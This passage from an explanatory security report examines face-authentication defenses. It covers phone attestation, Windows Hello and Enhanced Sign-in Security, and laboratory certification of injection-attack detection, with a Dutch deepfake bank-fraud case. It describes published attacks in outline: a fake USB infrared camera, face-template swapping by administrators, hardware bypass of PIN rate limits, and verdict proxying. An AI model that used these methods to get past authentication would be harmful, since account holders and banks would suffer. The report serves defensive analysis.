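The figures for the movement check come from the small Brno experiment, and nobody has run the two checks on the same attacks. If the two checks tend to miss the same attacks, the combined results will be worse than the table suggests.

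Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* gives advice on device checks that also applies to camera checks. It recommends collecting results before acting on them, to learn how many existing customers would be affected. This would show whether 14.6% is close to the service's own rate. Google also recommends a range of responses, such as allowing an action, allowing it with limits, asking for a further test or refusing, partly because attackers find a range harder to reproduce than a plain yes or no.

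### Attestation on phones

A web page must collect its evidence from a device that the attacker may control. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could falsify the answers to their camera tests, but consider the effort likely to exceed the benefit. That may change, because one skilled person can do the work once and let others reuse it.

Attestation makes falsification harder by relying on a key inside the phone's hardware. Android offers it in two forms. In key attestation, the more basic form, the phone signs a record of its state with a key that Google has provided to its protected hardware, and the service checks the record against Google's public certificate. The Play Integrity API lets an app request a verdict that combines such evidence with information about the app itself. The service reads the verdict on its own server and decides how to respond.

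The device part of the verdict can carry three labels. Since May 2025, all three have required hardware-backed evidence on phones running Android 13 or later, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. The table defines the labels for those phones and gives Apple's equivalent.

| Statement | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity, basic label | The check ran on a physical Android device | Whether someone has modified the operating system, and whether the device is answering on behalf of a virtual phone |
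| Play Integrity, device label | The device is genuine and certified, and it starts only the manufacturer's certified system | Whether the device has recent security fixes |
| Play Integrity, strong label | The device also received security updates within the last year | Whether the attacker knows a weakness that those updates did not fix |
| Play Integrity, app verdict | The app is the unmodified version that Google Play recognizes | Which picture the operating system gave the app |
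| Apple's App Attest | The request comes from a genuine copy of the app that holds a key in Apple's secure hardware | Whether someone has compromised the operating system, and which picture it gave the app |

The labels differ greatly in strength. A phone whose owner has removed its built-in restrictions can still receive the basic label, and Google offers no assurance about the security of a phone with only that label. The device label excludes such phones, so an attacker would have to find a weakness in a certified system before replacing its camera signal. None of the labels directly concerns the camera, so they make injection on the phone harder but do not show that a particular picture came through the lens.

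Stricter labels also affect honest customers. When Google began requiring a security update from the last year, it estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%. Many of the phones that lost the label presumably belong to ordinary people whose manufacturers no longer send updates. A bank that refused every phone without the strong label could turn away many of these people, giving attestation the same problem as the camera check. Google advises services to treat the labels as levels of trust and require more from less trusted phones.

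Attackers can also misuse a genuine verdict. Google describes proxying, in which someone obtains a valid verdict from an untampered phone and uses it for a request from another device. Some abusers generate valid verdicts in bulk on real phones and supply them to automated programs running elsewhere. Google's defenses include requiring a new verdict for each action, tying the verdict to the request, and optionally counting how many verdicts a phone has recently requested. Google has not published the share of injection attacks that these measures stop, so a service cannot use APCER and BPCER to compare attestation with the camera check.

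### Why a browser offers less

Play Integrity and App Attest provide attestation for installed apps, so a website opened in an ordinary browser cannot obtain it for its own page. The phone's hardware does not sign the browser's report of what the camera did.

A web page also has less control over the camera than a mobile app does. According to ISO's draft, an app can adjust more camera settings and may have access to unprocessed images and other sensors. It could, for example, compare the movement in the video with readings from the phone's motion sensor. Biometric Update's *Highly scalable biometric injection spoof attacks on the way* quotes French researchers who called the phone a good target because it is in the attacker's hands, and the browser "even more vulnerable".

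ISO's draft states in one example that software cameras cannot be used on a smartphone, yet in Verigram's data 1,066 attack sessions came from devices listed as Android. Some may have been altered phones, and others may have been computers set up to appear as phones. A website has only the information the browser reports, whereas an app could use the device label to rule out most devices of both kinds.

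A bank could therefore move its riskiest steps, such as opening an account or approving a new payee, from the website to its app. This would make those steps harder for customers without a suitable phone, and if the bank keeps the web route open for them, attackers can use it too.

### Signing the picture

An app can also link its attestation to one particular image. Google allows the app to include a digest, a short value computed from the data it is sending, in its request for a verdict. A face login could use this as follows:

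1. The server sends the app a new session identifier.
2. The app takes the picture and computes a digest of the picture and the identifier together.
3. The app requests a verdict that includes this digest, and sends the verdict and the picture to the server.
4. The server computes the digest again from the picture it received and compares the two.

If someone alters the picture after step 3, anywhere between the app and the server, the digests no longer match. A verdict from an earlier login also fails, because that session had a different identifier. Together with the device label and the app verdict, a match shows that an unmodified app on a certified phone sent this picture for this login, which is much more than a browser can show.

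The protection begins only when the app receives the picture. If an attacker has replaced the camera's signal before that point, the app computes a correct digest of a false picture and the server accepts it. ISO's draft calls for cryptographic protection along the whole channel from the capture device to the biometric system, including the link between the camera and the app. Protecting that link requires a camera that can identify itself and protect its own output, as in the most secure form of Microsoft's Windows Hello login.

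## Windows Hello: protecting the camera path and the stored face

Phone attestation does not cover the path from the lens to the operating system. On a Windows PC, Microsoft makes the operating system, and its login feature, Windows Hello, reads the camera, checks for a live person, compares the face and stores the template on the same PC. Microsoft therefore controls far more of the process than a web service such as AuthVisage does, but other companies build most of the PCs and choose their cameras and chips. Researchers have broken Windows Hello through the camera, the stored template and the PIN that users can enter instead of using their face. A stricter configuration resisted the camera and template attacks, but many PCs cannot run it.

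### How a face unlocks a key

A Windows Hello camera lights the face with invisible near-infrared light. Most phone and computer screens give off almost none of it, so a video replayed on a screen looks dark to the camera. Software on the PC checks that the face is live and compares it with the owner's template.

If both checks succeed, the PC unlocks a private key and does not send the picture anywhere. *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a series of articles by the German security company ERNW, explains that a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) protects these keys and that a face, fingerprint or PIN can unlock them. In Windows Hello for Business, the version for company networks, the PC can use the key to sign a one-time number from the company's login service, which then checks the signature.

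The login service therefore stores no face templates that could leak and receives no video that an attacker could replace. The University of Illinois' *Windows Hello for Business, Overview and How to Enable via Group Policy*, written for the university's IT staff, states that the biometric data never leaves the PC. A remote attacker cannot submit even a perfect deepfake to the login service, and needs either the PC that holds the key or control over that PC.

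The design has a weakness that ERNW calls a "loose coupling" between recognizing a person and logging them in. A password is itself an input to the login calculation, so a wrong password cannot produce the right result, but a face match supplies only a yes-or-no answer. The key is the same whichever face was accepted, so an attacker who can cause a false match needs no secret.

### The false camera of 2021

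In 2021, Omer Tsarfati, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, unlocked a Windows 10 PC without its owner's face. He connected a USB device that imitated a camera and supplied an infrared image of the owner (The Record, 2021). Windows normally rejects still pictures, but it checked infrared input less strictly than input from ordinary color cameras.

A stricter liveness check might have detected that the face did not move, but a recording of the owner would have supplied the movement. The underlying fault was that Windows accepted pictures from an external device without verifying that it was a genuine camera.

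According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the attack required that the owner already used face login and that the attacker had physical possession of the PC, infrared images of the owner and custom hardware. Microsoft's vulnerability record, *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021), lists no known use by criminals. An infrared portrait is harder to find than an ordinary photo, but Tsarfati (2021), in *Bypassing Windows Hello for Business and Pleasure*, listed converting color pictures into infrared ones as a topic for further work. He closed by advising against basing authentication on a public factor.

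On 13 July 2021, Microsoft released a fix that restricts face login to trusted cameras. For people who enroll after the update, Windows trusts the camera they enrolled with. People who had enrolled earlier had to enter their PIN once, presumably so that only someone who knew the PIN could keep using the current camera.

The fix has limits. Microsoft describes no cryptographic proof that a camera connected later is the one used at enrollment. It also offers an optional setting that blocks face login with any external camera, and suggests it for people who use one and might lose their PC while travelling, so it evidently still saw some risk. Face login also still works on PCs without the update.

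Trusting the camera also does not protect the recognition software from a misleading picture. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a later flaw that could let someone with physical access fool the face recognition step with manipulated input. STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2025) rates the flaw 5.1 out of 10 for severity and lists an official fix and no known exploitation.

### Enhanced Sign-in Security

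Microsoft's stronger answer to the false camera is Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), which protects the whole route from the camera to the key. Microsoft describes it in its technical documentation. A hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath Windows, sets aside memory that the rest of Windows cannot read or change. A login then goes as follows:

1. The camera writes its images directly into the protected memory, so no ordinary program can substitute others on the way.
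2. The matching software, which runs in the same protected area, compares the face with the template. It created that template itself and stored it on disk under a key that only the protected area can use.
3. If the face matches, the protected software authorizes the TPM, over a secure channel, to use the login key.

The PC's manufacturer has to list the built-in camera in a table in the PC's firmware, and the camera's own firmware has to support the protected route. The camera is therefore chosen at the factory, regardless of what someone plugs in later. Microsoft requires each fingerprint sensor to have a certificate, built in by its maker, that Windows can verify, but its documentation describes no such certificate for face cameras.

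Microsoft says ESS protects against the 2021 flaw, but only when it is turned on. A PC that supports ESS but has it turned off still needs the update.

### Replacing the stored face

Tsarfati's slides also listed manipulation of the biometric database as future work. ERNW took up the question four years later in a project for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). In July 2025 ERNW showed that someone with an administrator account on a PC could swap the identities attached to their own stored face and another user's. Each person's face then unlocked the other's company account.

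After the Black Hat security conference that summer, ERNW reported a more flexible version of the attack. The researchers made a face template on another machine, and the target PC accepted it in place of the victim's. The attacker could then use their own face to log in to the company network as the victim.

In both attacks, a live person sat in front of a genuine camera and their face matched the template on file, so the liveness check and the matcher worked correctly. The stored template was the wrong one, which places both attacks at point 6 on the map by Ratha and colleagues.

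Microsoft encrypts the templates, but Windows has to decrypt them before the user has supplied any secret, so everything needed for decryption is on the PC, where an administrator can reach it. ERNW concluded that storing the templates or their key in the TPM would bring no significant benefit, because Windows would still have to obtain the data without a secret from the user, and an attacker could do the same. A PIN avoids this problem because the user supplies a secret. Deriving a key from the face would also work in principle, but ERNW expects this would take a massive overhaul of the system.

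According to TechSpot, Microsoft replied that the attacker must already have administrator access and that ESS protects against the attack. The point about access has some force, because an administrator can already do a lot of damage on a PC. *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence* reports that software in a signed-in user's session can use the login keys without a new face or PIN check. An attacker who controls the PC while the victim is working may therefore not need to replace the stored face template. Template replacement matters most when the victim is away, and on shared PCs, where a local administrator's rights would otherwise not extend to a colleague's network account.

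ESS resisted the attack because only the protected area can use the keys to the templates, so an administrator working in ordinary Windows can neither read a stored face nor create a valid replacement. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reports the same result, and the IT blog BornCity quotes an ERNW researcher calling ESS "very effective". ERNW gives no success rates, but it and Microsoft agree that the configuration with ESS is secure against this attack.

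### What ESS leaves to the liveness check

The BSI published the full analysis, about 170 pages long, in July 2026 (ERNW, 2026). According to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026), the researchers examined a 2021 edition of Windows 10. They confirmed that a privileged attacker could alter enrollment records on PCs without ESS, and they also tested the face checks.

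Testers enrolled a facial mask and then logged in with it. The mask passed the liveness check, but because it had also been used at enrollment, the test does not show that a mask modelled on a victim would match the victim's template. In another test, people enrolled while wearing accessories such as scarves and glasses, and the system then accepted someone else in their place.

ESS is unlikely to change either result. The image of a mask in front of an approved camera still reaches the matcher unaltered, and the protected area gives poor and good templates the same protection. Companies can reduce the enrollment problem by supervising enrollment, which also makes it harder for someone to enroll the wrong face.

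### The PIN as a second way in

TechSpot reports that the ERNW researchers advise people to use a PIN instead of their face where ESS is missing. *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the BSI also concluded that a long PIN can be safer than biometrics without ESS.

Windows Hello lets a user log in with either a face or a PIN, so even an excellent face check does not protect a PC with a weak PIN. Short PINs are safe only because the TPM limits guessing to about one attempt every ten minutes. *Hello Again* (Seifert, 2026) shows how a team at the Technical University of Berlin defeated that limit on several PCs by modifying the hardware. On an HP laptop they could try 4.14 PINs a minute, so the length of the PIN matters.

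The next table gives the time needed to try every PIN. The six- and eight-digit figures in the last column assume that the speed on the HP laptop would stay the same.

| Length of PIN | With the limit working | With the limit defeated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days |
| 8 digits | 1,900 years | 46 years |

On average an attacker would need half as long, and less if the owner used a birthday as the PIN. TU Berlin's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026) recommends at least eight digits for new PINs, while Microsoft now recommends at least six. AMD has confirmed the flaw in its products and announced firmware updates for release between November 2026 and February 2027. Intel attributes the problem to another company's memory chips.

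These findings are consistent with the advice to prefer a PIN because the two attacks involve different attackers. The Berlin attack requires someone to hold the PC, open it and alter its hardware, which a thief could do. ERNW's attack requires administrator rights, which a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside the company's network might have. ESS protects face and fingerprint data, so it does not protect a four-digit PIN on a stolen laptop.

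The PIN is also becoming more prominent. Microsoft announced in *Expand passwordless access with confidence* (2026) that users will sign in with their PIN after a restart and can use their face only for later unlocks. A thief with a laptop that is switched off would then have only the PIN to attack. When the face check does not recognize someone right away, Windows now shows the PIN option beside it.

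### Excluded cameras and the off switch

ESS requires an approved infrared camera, a suitable chipset and firmware that the manufacturer has prepared for it. Thurrott's *Need to Know* explains that these parts add cost, so manufacturers put them only in select premium laptops. According to BornCity, ERNW's ThinkPads could not use ESS for face login because they had AMD chips and no secure camera sensor. Coverage has since widened. Microsoft says that ESS is on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, its category of PCs built for AI features, though some have no built-in sensor that supports it.

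ESS also excludes every external camera, which affects people with desktop PCs and those who use a monitor with the laptop closed. The University of Michigan's *Unable to Use External Webcam or Fingerprint Reader for Windows Hello* states that the university enforces ESS on all the PCs it manages and that external webcams will not work for login. Windows Central reports that ESS now supports some external fingerprint readers but still no external cameras. Microsoft has not explained the difference, but one possible reason is that the readers can do the matching inside certified hardware, while a camera has to send its pictures to the PC.

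ESS blocks face login for everyone with the wrong equipment, including people whose face login worked well before, though they can still enter a PIN. This exclusion would not appear in a BPCER. Checks such as Verigram's virtual-camera detector, by contrast, wrongly flag a percentage of genuine users.

Users can turn off Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) to log in with an external camera, but this removes the protection from the whole PC. If someone sets up a new PC by enrolling with an unsupported sensor first, ESS stays off, and on a shared PC the lowest level of protection applies to everyone. Turning ESS on later deletes the old enrollments and the login keys linked to them, so every user has to enroll again. A company that leaves the choice to its staff will probably have ESS on some PCs and not others, and an intruder with administrator rights can look for a PC without it.

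Apple avoids most of this by designing the camera, processor and operating system together. According to Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, the iPhone's camera projects more than 30,000 infrared dots to measure the depth of the face, takes infrared pictures, and signs the data before sending it to the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor. The camera also randomizes the order of its captures, so a recording is unlikely to fit the expected order. The Secure Enclave compares the faces, and Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* adds that only the Secure Enclave holds the key to the stored face data. Apple allows a biometric sensor in a separate accessory only after secure pairing with the Secure Enclave of a recent Mac. ESS achieves much the same isolation through protected memory and the PC maker's firmware, but Apple's signature comes from the sensor itself, which is closer to what ISO's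 injection draft calls for. Apple's pages describe the design but report no tests against attackers.

### What a remote service can borrow

A bank that matches faces on its own servers can isolate the matcher and the templates in the same way. Encrypting the database, as AuthVisage does, protects the templates if a disk is stolen, but not if the server's administrators can reach the key. ERNW's attack suggests that a service should consider who could swap two records unnoticed, as well as who could read them. The service could run the matcher in isolated memory, keep the decryption key there, and have the same isolated software sign each template together with the account it belongs to, so that a swapped record fails the signature check.

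Releasing a key is the more valuable idea, and a remote service such as a bank can use it without building any face recognition. The customer's device creates a passkey, a private key that the device unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the bank stores only the matching public key. At each login the bank receives a signature over a fresh number instead of video, so an attacker cannot inject video by that route or reuse a stolen copy of an earlier login. Microsoft's *MC1282568* (2026) describes such passkeys for its business login service, including on people's personal PCs.

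In exchange, the bank gives up its own check of the face. A valid signature shows that someone unlocked the key on the customer's device, but not whether they used a face or a PIN, or whose face it was. If one customer's laptop has ESS and an eight-digit PIN and another's has neither, the bank may be unable to tell them apart, even though the second is more vulnerable to thieves and intruders.

Attestation could narrow that gap, much as it does for phone apps. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) describes Windows baseline protection, a preview feature that combines several core safeguards into one measurable state and can back it with hardware attestation. The safeguards include the virtualization that ESS depends on, but Noureen does not list ESS itself or the camera, so a good result would confirm only part of what protects the face. An employer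 can refuse PCs that fall short and supply better ones, but a bank cannot choose its customers' computers.

A device key cannot establish who a new customer is. Windows Hello compares a face with one that somebody enrolled on the same PC, but a bank opening an account has no earlier enrollment to rely on. The bank needs something like the document check, face match and liveness check that DHS tested. It needs such checks again when a customer loses the device and asks to register another. If a deepfake passes the remote check then, the attacker receives a key, and every later login with it will be cryptographically valid.

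## Laboratory certification of injection-attack detection

When a customer registers a new device, the bank has to check a face sent over the network, usually with software it has bought. Several laboratories now test whether such software withstands injected video, and vendors advertise the results. A pass means that skilled testers spent some weeks trying to defeat the software and found no repeatable attack below a set level of difficulty. It does not establish how often attacks would succeed against the bank, and it covers only part of the bank's service.

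### The European specification and its successor

The tests follow CEN/TS 18099, a specification from the European standards body CEN. CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional application, with an initial life of three years. It planned to ask its members after two years whether to make the specification a full European standard. The Swedish standards institute's catalogue lists a new edition, approved on 16 February 2026, with the same scope and exclusions.

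The working draft of ISO's international version, ISO/IEC 25456, dates from April 2025. It builds on the European text and follows much the same outline, and ISO plans to publish the standard in 2027. Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, edits both documents. The numbers below come from ISO's draft and may change, but they fit well with the European tests that vendors have reported.

The test also uses the draft's distinction between injection method and injected content, so an attack type is one method paired with one kind of content. As in presentation-attack testing, all fakes from one production process, such as one face-swap program, count as one kind of content.

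Testers must first get at least one injection method to work, starting with the simplest content. If they cannot do so in the time allowed, they do not need to make any deepfakes.

### Levels, time and skill

An evaluation starts from the security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should withstand and its defences. The vendor may write this document, but the laboratory must confirm that it covers all existing threats. At the two upper levels, the testers must also try attack methods and content that the document does not list.

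| Level | Injection methods | Kinds of false content | Time | Attacks the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Vendor's own declaration, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory | Up to 19 points |
| Substantial | At least 2 | At least 10 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| High | At least 3 | At least 15 | At least 30 person-days | Any that the laboratory considers practical |

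Testing at the basic level includes no injection attacks, so a claim of conformity means little unless it states the level. The 25 days allowed for testing at the substantial level also cover writing the security target, making the fakes and preparing the report, which leaves fewer days for attacks.

Testers use points to measure how hard an attack is. They have discovered a vulnerability when an attack gets through once, and exploited it when they repeat the attack at least once. They then score seven factors: time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's face, and how closely the login is supervised. Each factor gets one score for discovering the vulnerability and another for exploiting it. Getting a picture of someone's face scores zero for both because it is easy.

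The next table scores a hypothetical attack that takes a team of specialists more than 25 days to develop. In one case, only an expert with custom-built equipment can repeat it. In the other, the specialists have turned it into a finished tool that anyone can use within an hour.

| Criterion | Discovering it | Repeating it as an expert | Repeating it with a finished tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 3 | 0 |
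| Expertise | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Inside knowledge | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Victim's face | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 15 | 0 |

When an expert carries out the attack, it scores 27 + 15 = 42 points, which is above the substantial level. A product vulnerable to it can still pass at that level, and the draft calls the remaining vulnerability a residual risk. With the finished tool the score is 27, and the same product fails. A certificate can therefore become out of date when somebody turns an attack into a finished tool, even though the product's vulnerability has not changed. Yambay, of the testing company iBeta, regards this as a strength of the scheme. He told Biometric Update that scores will fall as expertise and materials become easier to get, which keeps the levels matched to what real attackers can do. That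 works for the next evaluation but does not update certificates that vendors already hold.

### Genuine users and the pass rule

The laboratory also has to run at least 300 genuine transactions, because a product that rejected everyone would stop every attack. The rate of wrongful rejections should match the rate in the security target, and the draft recommends a maximum of 15%.

The draft sets no permitted miss rate for attacks. A system fails if a single repeatable attack at or below the chosen level succeeds, and the draft defines error rates only for genuine users. The approach works like a penetration test, in which someone looks for a way in, whereas NIST's tests count misses over thousands of images. Carta describes the approach as "deterministic" and warns that no system is invulnerable.

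The rule is strict about the attacks that testers find, but a laboratory can easily overlook an attack that seldom works. If a fake gets through once in 100 tries on average, a tester who tries it 60 times has a 45% chance of seeing it succeed.

### Two certificates, two separate tests

CEN's text excludes presentation attacks, cryptographic mechanisms, attacks at any other point in the system, and fakes that the product rejects only because of poor image quality.

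An injection test may well exercise the liveness check, because CEN allows PAD software to count as a defence against injected content. But the test excludes presentation attacks, such as holding a photo or mask up to a genuine camera, so ISO's draft strongly recommends a separate ISO/IEC 30107-3 evaluation for products that also match faces. BixeLab, an independent laboratory, offers the two as distinct tests. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes one of its presentation-attack evaluations, which used 100 attacks.

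A vendor certified for both presentation attack detection (PAD) and injection-attack detection may have earned the certificates with different software versions or thresholds, so neither result shows how the two checks perform together. Using both checks also increases wrongful rejections. If a separate injection check rejects the recommended maximum of 15% of genuine users, the PAD check rejects 5%, and the errors are independent, the service would reject 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 19% of genuine users.

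Excluding cryptography leaves out some of the strongest protections against injection, such as phone attestation and the protected camera path in Windows Hello. Testers may notice if an attack gets around such a mechanism, but they do not check whether it is implemented correctly, so they could miss a weakness that takes longer to find than the time they have.

### FIDO's joint measure

FIDO certification covers liveness and matching together, and the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets limits on the resulting IAPAR. Laboratories measure IAPAR with 15 people and 14 kinds of presentation attack, six easier and eight harder, and calculate it separately for each kind.

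FIDO runs two programmes with different limits. For a component that unlocks a login key on a person's own device, the limit is 15% at the lower levels and 7% at the higher ones. For software that compares a selfie with an identity document, the limit is 7% for each kind of attack and 4% overall. The remote check has the tighter limit, which makes sense because an attacker usually also needs the device to attack a device component.

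These limits still leave a persistent attacker a substantial chance of success. FIDO mentions that a device may allow five face checks before it switches to a PIN or password. If the tries are independent, an attack at the 15% limit succeeds at least once in five tries 56% of the time, and one at the 7% limit does so 30% of the time. Many certified products will do much better than the limit, but certification guarantees only that they meet it.

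FIDO also has a rule for device components that combine several checks. The vendor must disclose whether the product always collects everything before it decides, or uses the first result to determine whether to run a further check. In the second case, the laboratory must design a test for that sequence. AuthVisage works this way, asking for head turns only when its passive check raises doubts. It is a remote service and so falls outside this programme, but such a test would measure the sequence, which its designers did not.

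The FIDO programmes cover face matching and presentation attacks, and since 2023 the attacks used in testing have included deepfake videos. They do not certify protection against injection, and FIDO certifies document checks under separate requirements. A bank that wanted independent evidence for remote account opening would need at least three certificates, and none of them would give the share of impostors who get through the whole procedure.

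### All attacks blocked

iBeta launched its injection test in June 2026. It tests against the European specification up to the high level. At the substantial level, its testers use substitute cameras and emulated phones, and at the high level they also modify the phone's operating system. Yambay put the limit for the substantial level at 39 points, as in ISO's draft, and the limit for the high level at 49. iBeta does not require the dedicated injection detector to stop the attack. If any other part of the system blocks it, that counts as well, so the result describes a group of protections without showing which of them did the work.

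Demand for such tests is growing, partly because European rules require trust service providers to complete them by the end of 2026 (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). Burt (2026), in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, counted eight providers that had passed an independent assessment by September.

Published results for injection-attack detection are nearly perfect. In October 2026, Idemia Public Security's WebCapture SDK (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026) blocked every attack in BixeLab's evaluation (Burt, 2026). An earlier BixeLab test of Oz Forensics' development kits for websites, Android and iOS found that all three missed no attacks and rejected no genuine users (Biometric Update, *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*). Perfect detection of injection attacks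 does not imply perfect detection of photos and masks; for example, Idemia's active liveness system missed 3.3% of presentation attacks in the Homeland Security Rally.

BixeLab tested Aware's Intelligent Liveness with 600 injection attempts, using ten kinds of false content and four methods, and none got through (ID Tech Wire, 2026). *Aware's Intelligent Liveness Blocks 600 Injection Attacks, Achieves 0% Error Rate* reports that the software also accepted all 300 genuine transactions. ID Tech Wire's total of 900 test scenarios evidently includes those 300, so only 600 of them tested resistance to attack.

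Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one for which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

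If none of n attack attempts succeeds, we can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 600 attempts, the limit is 0.5%, or one in 200. A product that stopped all 100 attempts in a smaller test could have a rate of up to 3%. If none of the 300 genuine transactions is wrongly rejected, the limit on the wrongful rejection rate is 1%.

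The 600 attempts were not independent, however, because BixeLab reused the same ten kinds of content. If a product reliably catches videos made with one face-swap program, the sixtieth video from that program adds little information. The next table shows how the limit depends on what one counts. It uses the exact formula and assumes that BixeLab divided its attempts evenly.

| What one counts | Number | Highest rate compatible with zero successes |
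|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 600 | 0.5% |
| Attempts with one kind of content | 60 | 4.9% |
| Attempts with one method and one kind of content | 15 | 18% |
| Kinds of content | 10 | 26% |

The last row, unlike the others, treats the ten kinds as a random sample of all the fakes an attacker might choose. On that assumption, up to 26% of those fakes could still get through. This figure is only a rough guide, because laboratories choose their content deliberately, but it is more relevant than the other rows to an attacker who looks for the one kind that works.

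iProov's result has a different limitation. iProov (2026) reports that the laboratory Ingenium spent 40 days on its product, under requirements stricter than CEN's high level, with at least three injection methods and 15 kinds of content ready. No method worked, so the testers never delivered any of the false faces. The product rejected 1.3% of genuine users, according to iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*.

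This is strong evidence that the defences against injection methods work, stronger than it would be if testers had tried each of the three methods only once, because they can vary each method many times in 40 days. But the evaluation never reached the deepfake check, which examines the injected content. The bank will depend on that check if somebody finds a working injection method next year. A laboratory could measure it by switching off the injection defences and injecting the 15 fakes.

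### Thirteen products with a bypass

In November 2026, the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo reported at least one bypass in each of the five face-check software kits and eight finance apps they had examined on Android (Laskov, 2026, *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*).

Borgogno and Bernardo's finding and the clean certificates can both be correct. A laboratory reports the results of a limited set of attacks, and the 3/n rule extends those results only to further attacks of the same mix. Borgogno and Bernardo looked for any technique that worked. If one technique defeats a product every time but the laboratory did not try it, the laboratory can correctly record zero successes in 600 attempts, while an attacker who knows the technique will succeed on the first try.

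The two researchers spent eight months on 13 products. If both worked full time, they had about 26 person-days for each product, almost the same as for certification at the substantial level. Their advantage was probably that they could try a technique discovered in one product on the next, whereas a laboratory on a contract for one vendor has less reason to build up attacks in this way.

The products may also differ. Laskov does not name the kits or the apps, so it is unclear whether any of them had passed an injection test. If the 13 were a random sample of such products, the same formula in reverse would put the share with a bypass at 79% or more. But researchers tend to choose targets that look promising, and some of the apps may contain the same kits, so the real share could be lower. The public record of certified products is biased toward passes, because ISO's draft lets the vendor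 keep the laboratory's report private. It shows eight or more passes and no failures, so the public cannot tell how many products failed.

The scope of certification may also explain the bypasses. A certificate for a software kit covers the kit in the configuration that its vendor submitted. For FIDO certification, for instance, the laboratory tests a remote service on a separate copy that the vendor sets up away from its commercial systems. A bank then builds the kit into its own app. If the app lets the phone decide whether the face check succeeded, an attacker may be able to change that decision without injecting a picture, and CEN/TS 18099 does not cover this attack. Laskov does not describe the individual bypasses, so it is unknown how many were of this kind.

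Running the two researchers' techniques against certified products would show how much of the gap comes from the products and how much from the tests. Until someone does this, the laboratory's full report is more useful to a bank than the certificate. ISO's draft requires the report to give the number of attack types, kinds of content and volunteers, and to list the vulnerabilities the testers found, including any that scored too high to count.

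## Two frauds against working services: ABN AMRO and Brazil's gov.br

Investigators of a real fraud can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, whereas a certification laboratory knows how many it made. Even so, we can partly reconstruct two recent cases in which false faces got past a working service, using court and police reports. A man in Amsterdam opened 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, and a group in Brazil got into about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the login service for the federal government's websites and apps. ABN AMRO was dealing with new customers, whereas the Brazilian government already held photographs of its users.

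### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

To open an account at ABN AMRO from home, an applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the bank checks that they show the same person. In March 2026, prosecutors told the Amsterdam district court that a man had combined other people's documents with altered pictures of his own face (DutchNews.nl, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). They said some of the documents came from social media and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat to rent and sent a copy when asked.

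The fraud came to light when one application paired a woman's document with a selfie of a man. ABN AMRO then investigated and found the other fraudulent applications. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by the security training company Brightside, reports that a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the automated check had missed it. The altered selfie blended the features of two people, so it could score well against the document while still looking like a man. Checking the selfie against the sex printed on the document uses different information from the face matcher, so it can catch a fake that the matcher misses.

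The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. But several of the pictures and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

On 17 June 2026 the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, as prosecutors had asked. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, gives a final count of 47 accounts, all opened in 2025, one more than at the March hearing. Criminals used some of them for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as a bank employee, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026).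 Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that the man must also pay the bank just over €13,000 in compensation, about twice the €6,240 that prosecutors had requested. That amount may not include the losses of people who received the helpdesk calls.

The comparison of selfie and document clearly failed. ABN AMRO may or may not have run a liveness check, and Brightside points out that public reports do not establish how the false selfies reached the bank. PAD should have caught them if they were pictures held up to the camera, but only injection-attack detection is designed to catch a replaced camera signal.

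The document check also failed to stop him. He had obtained copies, so he probably never held most of the original documents and must have shown the bank reproductions or forgeries. Prosecutors did accuse him of forging documents. In the terms of the Homeland Security tests, he probably needed a false face and a false document to pass together. With two of the best products and independent errors, that would work about once in 6,700 attempts, yet he did it 47 times. ABN AMRO's checks may have been weaker than those products, and nobody has published how often he tried. The independence assumption is also a poor fit for one person who finds a method that works and repeats it.

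### About 3,000 accounts on gov.br

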